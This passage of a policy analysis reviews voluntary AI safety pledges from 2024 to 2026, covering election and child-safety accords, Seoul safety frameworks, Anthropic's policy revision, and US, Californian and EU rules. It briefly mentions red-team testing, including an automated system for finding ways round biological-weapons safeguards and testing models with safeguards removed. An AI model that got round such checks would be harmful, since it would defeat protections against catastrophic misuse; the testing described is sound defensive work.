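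The ratings are a poor guide to what companies did. The reviewers accepted every claim as true, which favours companies that write well about themselves. The Brennan Center's *Appendix* (2025) attributes 65.5% of the "not met" ratings to companies that sent no report, some of which may have done what they pledged.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) gives AI labs and public policies some of the credit. But this outcome does not show that the accord worked, because the companies did not agree on a way to measure how much deceptive content people tried to make or how much got through. The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

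### The child-safety principles

Thorn and All Tech Is Human organised the second agreement. Thorn is a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human works on responsible technology. Hugging Face and Inflection helped write the underlying paper, according to Thorn (2024), but neither signed the agreement. Hugging Face's absence matters more because it hosts other people's models.

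The promises are more concrete than the Munich ones. Companies undertook to:

- remove abuse images from training data, report them, and address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content;
- test models for their ability to produce abuse material, and make AI-generated images identifiable;
- block abusive requests, and assess models before hosting them;
- remove "nudifying" services, which undress people in photographs, from their platforms and search results.

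Meta added in its own announcement that it would apply the principles "as appropriate" (Meta (2024)).

Signatories also agreed to publish their progress. Civitai (which hosts models made by its users), Invoke (which sells image-generation software) and Metaphysic (which makes AI video for film studios) reported quarterly at first. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) was the first annual report on all eleven companies and covered the year to April 2025. The table gives the most informative figures, with a later one from Amazon. NCMEC is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of abuse material in the United States.

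| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 1,098,047 suspected abuse items removed from training data in 2025 |
| Anthropic | 859 abuse images uploaded by users, all reported to NCMEC; every model tested |
| Civitai | 338,292 abusive prompts; 282 models removed; 191 AI-generated abuse images found in outputs and reported |
| Google | More than 600 suspected uploads reported in 2024; over 700,000 model responses evaluated in child-safety tests |
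| Invoke | 3,302 abusive prompts, all reported |
| Metaphysic | No abuse material found; all datasets checked |
| Mistral AI | No abuse images found in uploads; no count of abusive prompts available |

These counts depend on both how much abuse occurred and how well each company detected it, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. Thorn did not audit the figures. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI met the reporting duty by linking to their own documents.

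Amazon's million items are especially easy to misread because NCMEC's form had only one box for generative AI. Many readers took the reports for a wave of images made by AI, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains. Amazon had found the material by scanning its training data, which it links to the 2024 principles, and it removed and reported the material as they require. But the reports were of little use to investigators. An NCMEC official called them "inactionable" because Amazon did not disclose where it had found the images, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon replied that scanning training data could not provide the same detail as consumer services.

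The most useful part of Thorn's reporting is the list of promises a company has not yet carried out, but this analysis was optional for companies. The annual report includes such lists throughout for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral, while most entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contain only the company's account. The small companies had agreed to more scrutiny, which a reader could easily mistake for worse performance.

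Civitai provides the best evidence that the principles changed what a company did. In July 2024 Thorn noted that Civitai was not checking the images its service produced and had no strategy against nudifying tools. In October Civitai reported no progress, citing other priorities. By January 2025 it was scanning outputs and had banned nudifying workflows, according to Thorn (2025). Both changes closely match Thorn's criticism, but the sequence doesn't prove that the criticism caused them.

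Civitai was slower to keep the promise that concerned its core business. By April 2025 it still did not test new models for abusive capabilities before hosting them, and it blamed a lack of hardware and automated tools. It had added safeguards to only one series of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. Portnoff and Simpson note that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the base model offenders used most on dark-web forums devoted to child abuse.

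Anthropic also had unfinished work a year after signing. It was still setting up a system to match its training data against lists of known abuse images. The delay was less dangerous than it would have been at a company selling an image generator, because Anthropic's models produced only text.

### The commitments on intimate images

In May 2024 the White House asked companies to act against image-based sexual abuse, which includes both abuse images of children and intimate images of adults published without consent. Four months later the White House (2024) announced three commitments:

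1. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages many developers train on, would source their datasets responsibly and safeguard them from such images.
2. All except Common Crawl would stress-test their models during development to guard against abusive outputs.
3. The same five would remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

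Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had already made the first two promises about children in April, in nearly the same words. Extending them to adults was new, and so was the promise to remove nudity, though the qualification leaves that decision to each company. Google, Meta and Stability AI did not sign. The White House listed separate measures by Google and Meta, some of which they had already taken.

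Nobody had to report on these commitments, so there is little evidence about them. In Thorn's report on child safety, Anthropic wrote that it was still adopting measures to keep non-consensual intimate images out of its training data. Mistral, which had not signed, reported removing all nudity from its training images, which was more than the signatories had promised.

### Content provenance and the C2PA standard

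Two of the three agreements include promises about content provenance, a record of where a picture, video or recording came from and how it was made. One way to keep this record is signed metadata, which the shared C2PA standard uses. The software that creates an image attaches a description, including whether AI was involved, and a cryptographic signature that reveals later changes to the description. But anyone can remove the metadata, for instance by taking a screenshot, and the image then carries no record of its origin.

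A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound. It is harder to remove than metadata, but reading it requires the right detector.

By the spring of 2025, companies were marking AI-generated content in different ways. OpenAI and Metaphysic used C2PA for everything they generated. Amazon put invisible watermarks in its images and videos but added C2PA metadata only to the images. Google required its audiovisual applications to use a robust method such as SynthID. Meta marked its images with watermarks and an older photographic standard, IPTC, although its social networks could read C2PA labels on users' uploads. Civitai and Invoke used their own metadata.

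The pledges probably explain little of this. Google joined C2PA's steering committee about a week before the Munich accord, which mentions C2PA only as an example of what companies might use. The 2023 watermarking promise had also already encouraged similar steps. Mistral told Thorn that it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before settling its approach, so the law mattered more for at least one signatory. The child-safety principles more plausibly influenced Metaphysic, which reported adopting C2PA within three months of signing them.

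C2PA has spread least in open-source releases, where abusers have the most freedom. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) puts the adoption of provenance methods in these releases at "nearly zero". People who run an open model on their own computers can usually switch off any feature that marks its images.

### Grok and the companies that did not sign

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed people, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company finally blocks nude image generation*. Some of the images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate,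 a campaign group.

It would be natural to call this a broken pledge, but xAI had signed none of the three agreements.

| Agreement | xAI | X |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | No |
| Munich election accord | No | Yes, for election content until the end of 2024 |
| Child-safety principles | No | No |
| Image-abuse commitments | No | No |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Yes | No |

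The closest xAI came to a relevant promise was in the EU code. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* points out that by signing that chapter, xAI committed to identifying risks that include child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Unlike the 2024 pledges, the code is tied to a law. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, but those concern severe risks and do not mention sexual images.

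xAI restricted the feature in January 2026, after Ofcom, the British media regulator, had begun an investigation. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January (Common Sense Media's *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026)). The restrictions did not end the problem. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform. The following month Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build in permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*.

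The Grok case therefore does not show whether signatories keep narrow pledges. It does show a weakness of all voluntary agreements: the company most willing to offer a harmful feature has the least reason to sign. The pledges may not explain why the companies that did sign behaved better, since those companies may have signed because they had no wish to sell such a feature.

### Whether narrow pledges are kept better

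The Brennan Center's figure of two-thirds is not directly comparable with the scores for the broad White House pledge. It counts any commitment that a company wrote about, even in little detail, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of specific actions.

The three agreements are about equally narrow in subject, but their records differ widely. Only the child-safety principles produced regular figures and a documented change at a signatory. They were also the only ones with an organisation that kept asking for reports and published what was missing. The law also helped, because possessing or making abuse images of children is a crime and US companies must report any they find, whereas deceptive election content is often legal.

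A company's habits also seem to matter more than the breadth of its promise. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft answered every request about the election accord, and all three ranked in the top four in the study of the White House pledge. X signed a narrow accord but gave a vague answer.

### What remains in force in 2026

The Munich commitments expired at the end of 2024. The Munich Security Conference hosted a discussion among signatories, officials and researchers in February 2025, but this did not renew the commitments. The image-abuse commitments have no end date, but nobody is responsible for checking compliance, and the government's announcement is now available only on an archived website.

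The child-safety principles are still in use. Thorn has moved to annual reports for companies "who choose to participate", whereas the original promise was that every signatory would report. It has also worked with the UK AI Security Institute to extend the principles into a safety protocol, and led a group at the IEEE, an engineering body, in drafting an international standard based on them. The group voted in September 2025 to put its draft to a ballot. If the standard is finished, auditors could test companies against it.

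An EU ban on AI tools for nudification, the conduct that made Grok notorious, took effect in the first week of December 2026. It applies to companies whether or not they signed a pledge.

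## 2024 to 2026: the Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks they produced

The 2024 pledges on elections, child safety and intimate images dealt with misuse that was already common. Developers also made promises about dangers that were still mostly hypothetical, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. At an international summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, they agreed to let governments test models before release. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, they agreed to set limits in advance on how much risk was acceptable and to publish those limits.

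### Testing before release

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published outlines of their safety policies shortly before the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the testing promise. Britain's new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was to do the testing. The public statement did not specify which models the institute would test, how early, or what a developer would do if a test went badly.

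This vagueness soon caused an argument. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four companies had yet to give the institute access. By then Anthropic had launched Claude 3 and Meta had launched Llama 3, so both had had a chance to keep the promise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The companies had some reason to hesitate, since the institute was only months old and they wanted to know what it would test for and how long the testing would take.

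Access improved later that year. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US institute, and by December the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from both companies. At least two of the companies therefore kept the promise, though late.

### What companies promised in Seoul

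The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the first 16 signatories:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
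- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- China: Zhipu, now called Z.ai

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later: the chipmaker Nvidia, the US coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. Seven of the first 16 companies, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, had never signed the White House commitments.

Part of the Seoul text, as reproduced by AGORA, repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item. The new part was the safety framework, which each company had to publish by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In it, a company had to do five things:

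1. Explain how it assesses severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how it chose them, and give examples.
3. Describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.
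5. Assign people and resources to the work, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

Each company chose its own thresholds, though it was supposed to seek input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the countries at Seoul agreed to develop shared thresholds and aimed to have proposals ready to discuss in Paris. The Paris summit produced none, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

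The text also gives companies two ways to avoid disclosure. It applies only to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a developer some way behind could argue that it has nothing to report. Companies may also withhold information that is commercially sensitive to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit", and they judge this themselves, though they are still supposed to share it with trusted actors such as governments.

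### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tracks the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table groups all 20 signatories by what they had published by March 2025.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published before 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Magic, Naver, OpenAI |
| Framework published in February 2025, by the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
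| Framework published by March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Draft only | xAI |
| Something else | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Little changed afterwards. In December 2025 METR listed the same 12 frameworks, with xAI's no longer marked as a draft. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on evidence up to 3 June 2026, records that Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a safety framework. Inflection has the best excuse for not publishing one, because Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. Mistral, by contrast, has kept releasing large models.

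The dates are good evidence that the pledge changed what companies published, except for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already had frameworks when they signed. Five companies published their first frameworks in the days before the deadline, and xAI produced its draft as the summit opened. No law then required such a document. The EU was drafting a code of practice that would require one, and this may have encouraged some of the companies, but it doesn't explain why they published in the same fortnight.

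### What the frameworks contain

Some companies published frameworks that left out part of what they had promised in Seoul. METR compared the 12 frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). All 12 described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only six (Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave both. The Seoul promise covers both development and deployment, so fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had written all of it into their own policies.

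Cohere's framework departs furthest from the Seoul commitments. Cohere had pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be considered intolerable, but its framework concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Those are reasonable concerns for a company that sells to businesses.

A stricter assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria for good risk management. Anthropic came first with about a third of the available points. The criteria go beyond what the companies had promised, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its pledge.

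Even the more complete frameworks can lead to different decisions about the same model, as OpenAI's and Meta's rules on biological weapons could in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe danger | Helping a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Helping small groups of low or moderate skill to carry out complex laboratory work for known, medium-impact weapons |
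| More severe danger | Helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the production of a threat without human help | Helping well-resourced experts to produce high-impact agents, or to develop new ones |
| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" the attack |
| Consequence | Safeguards before release for the first danger, and during development for the second | A halt to development if the model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk |

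Suppose a new model could give a biology student real help in making a known pathogen, and a competitor's model already on the market gives the same help. OpenAI would compare its model with the tools of 2021, find that it had crossed the threshold, and need safeguards before releasing it. Meta could conclude that its model did not uniquely enable anything and was therefore below the critical threshold. Meta's lower thresholds depend on how much help a model gives, so it might still add safeguards, but it would not have to stop.

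Meta's framework also gave the company more choice of safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that the framework did not prescribe a fixed set and gave examples such as filtering and staged release. Meta has since replaced the framework with a more detailed one.

Some companies have acted on their frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter protections, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) writes that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its policy, and that some other companies have adopted similar ones. This is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist and cost money to run, so they are better evidence than a published document that a framework can change what a company does.

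*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows the rest of its framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 stood out for having promised to commission such reviews. A year later, Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI and Google said they were still doing so. No independent party has confirmed all four answers.

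### Alleged breaches by Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and offered it to all users within days, but did not publish a model card until mid-April. The first version contained little about dangerous capabilities, and Google published a fuller one at the end of the month. In an open letter in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

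Google had explained in the spring that the March release was experimental and that documentation would follow. In reply to the letter, it said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The Seoul text partly supports Google, because it requires companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but sets no deadline. But calling a release experimental is a weak excuse when anyone can use the model.

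The delayed test results showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which Google sets below the level it considers dangerous. Google responded by testing more often and bringing forward its safeguards, as its framework required. The framework worked inside the company, but the public learned of the result only after it had started using the model.

xAI's case is simpler. Its draft of February 2025 applied only to future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May without one. In July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without publishing a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not release the results at the time. It published the finished framework on 20 August, six months after the Paris summit,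 and is not known to have explained the delay.

xAI's finished document has not satisfied critics. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure in it for deciding about release when a model crosses a threshold. If that is right, xAI could discover that a model was dangerous and still release it without breaking its own rules.

### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so: OpenAI would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

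Public acknowledgement is a useful condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI meets it. The condition about overall risk is much weaker, because a second dangerous model may add little to the danger from the first. The clause therefore partly offsets the strict comparison with the tools of 2021, because OpenAI could release the second model with weaker safeguards even though it would still classify the model as dangerous.

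Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision, in the same revision, to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

Anthropic had this kind of exception before OpenAI did. Its first policy, in September 2023, allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic extended the exception in October 2024 to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It put the exception in a footnote, where many readers missed it.

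### Anthropic's revision of 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, under which it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons but moved its strictest planned security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, to the recommendations.

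Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But slower laboratory studies did not prove that the risk was high. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety rules. Finally, some protections that the old policy would have required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve.

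Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Joint pledges are supposed to solve this problem, which was Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

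The argument is coherent, but almost any developer could use it to justify not stopping, because each can point to the others. Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had required giving up a model, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and had warned that it might. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise. Karnofsky is right about the policy's wording, but Anthropic did little to correct that impression, which helped its reputation.

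Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research centre GovAI, were critical of the revision at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own rules. A report admitting high risk is also not a credible warning to governments, whereas a pause would have been. Even so, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one it would not have followed.

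In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and a list of safety goals with target dates. It completed one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. The test was whether the system did better than the outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)).

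Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also do so if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will match their precautions. This is closer to an offer of cooperation than to a promise. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. Competitors could supply some of it by publishing more about their safeguards.

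It is debatable whether the new policy is compatible with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires, but it no longer promises unconditionally to stop when it cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds. If the commitments allow companies to make that kind of change, then the central commitment was never binding on any of them.

The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. All four were among the six companies whose frameworks had included conditions for halting both development and deployment.

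### From voluntary publication to legal duty

Legislators made safety frameworks compulsory while companies were loosening theirs. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

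This is a big change from Seoul, where a company risked only its reputation. But developers still write the frameworks and choose the thresholds, so a company that fears prosecution could promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy may have no consequences under that part of the law.

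SB 53 probably adds most in areas where companies had promised the least, such as incident reporting. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act sets the ordinary limit at 72 hours, and Illinois has followed with a similar law, according to Ziosi (2026). Ziosi's study for the Carnegie Endowment of how to implement SB 53, *Trust but Verify*, recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, since the state otherwise has to take much of what companies report on trust.

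The European Union's rules are more detailed. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter must write a framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must address four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation (*The EU Code of Practice*). OpenAI signed three months after it stopped requiring tests for political disinformation, so European rules restored part of the requirement it had dropped.

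The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta, which has a public framework, refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Mistral signed the code but has never published the framework it promised in Seoul. It may have written one that the public has not seen, since the code requires a company to show its framework to the AI Office.

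### The Chinese companies' pledge

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, made a separate set of AI Safety Commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

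These promises resemble the general part of the Seoul text and the earlier White House commitments. That suggests wide agreement on basic precautions, even between companies whose governments are rivals. But the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds or to publish a framework by a fixed date.

Chinese law requires providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content, correct their models and report to the authorities, but these rules have little to do with catastrophic risks. By June 2026, none of the three Chinese companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had published a safety framework. The institute's reviewers gave both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus for safety frameworks, although only Z.ai had promised in Seoul to publish one.

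## 2025: the reversal of US federal AI safety policy and its effect on coordination

While California and the European Union were turning safety promises into law, the US federal government gave up part of the role it had taken on in 2023. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Over the next year his administration renamed the government's AI testing institute, dropping the word "safety", and tried to deter states from regulating AI. The government nevertheless continued to test unreleased models in cooperation with developers, and by May 2026 this testing covered more companies than before.

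### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. For frontier developers, its main provision was a duty to report to the government. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The text in the Federal Register (2023) required developers of the most powerful models to disclose:

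- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, including tests for help with biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the larger figure. But companies also had to report plans to train models above the thresholds, so the duty could apply before anyone had trained a model that large.

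The order gave the government no power to block a release, and the public did not see the reports. But it did require companies to report on the security of their model weights, about which they published very little. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 signatories of the 2023 White House pledge a zero in this area.

The reporting duty did not last long enough for anyone to judge it. The Commerce Department began applying it in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports that September, but had not finished the rule when Trump took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Biden's AI order among 78 revoked actions. It criticises his policies on diversity, immigration and climate but gives no reason for revoking the AI order. Trump gave a reason later in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework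 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calling the order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". No company is known to have delayed a model because of the duty.

### From the Paris summit to the AI Action Plan

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation and the United States refused to sign the declaration on responsible development, according to Fortune (2025). Britain didn't sign either. Days later Britain, like the United States, shifted from safety to security when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation.

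Biometric Update reported that in early March the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the US AI Safety Institute, sent new terms to the institute's industry consortium. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, writes that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

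Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticizes censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

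The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described this as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). That is mostly right for weapons and cyberattacks, but Biden's order also listed the ability to evade human control as a danger of powerful models, and Lutnick's list omits it.

The administration published its AI Action Plan, which has more than 90 policy goals, on 23 July (R Street Institute, *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that one goal was for CAISI to work with frontier developers to evaluate national security risks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on these evaluations because it states that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national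 security risks.

The plan also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk management framework, according to the extracts in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The 2023 White House pledge refers companies to that framework, so revising the framework could narrow their commitments without anyone amending the pledge.

### The order against state laws

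In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump tried to limit those laws through Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge them in court, ordered a review of them and threatened to withhold some federal funding, including broadband money (AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* adds that the administration was to ask Congress for a single national standard that would override conflicting state rules.

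An executive order cannot repeal state laws, and this order did not stop the main ones. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. A national standard would matter more, because Congress could override the state laws. If it did so without requiring safety frameworks itself, publishing them would again be voluntary for American companies, except where European law applied.

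### What ended and what continued

| Arrangement | Before the reversal | By mid-2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Developers of the largest models reported to the Commerce Department | No federal equivalent | Ended |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two, on new terms, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Grew |
| Industry consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium, with different aims | Renamed |
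| 2023 White House pledge | 16 signatories | 16 signatories | Continued on paper |
| International summits | US endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations | US refused the Paris declaration and endorsed the one from New Delhi in February 2026 | Interrupted |

The testing agreements are the most important arrangement to survive the reversal. Under the original August 2024 agreements, the institute received major new models before and after release and planned to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements had limits from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not make the testing transparent to the public or include every frontier developer.

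CAISI widened the coverage on 5 May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do when its protections are bypassed. These details come from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A taskforce of government specialists that helps with the testing had grown to include more than ten agencies (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*).

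xAI's signature is notable because the company had never joined the 2023 pledge or the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. NIST did not disclose which terms changed.

Some evidence suggests that the testing was useful. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had then fixed them. This is better evidence than the number of evaluations, because a company can submit a model for testing and ignore the result.

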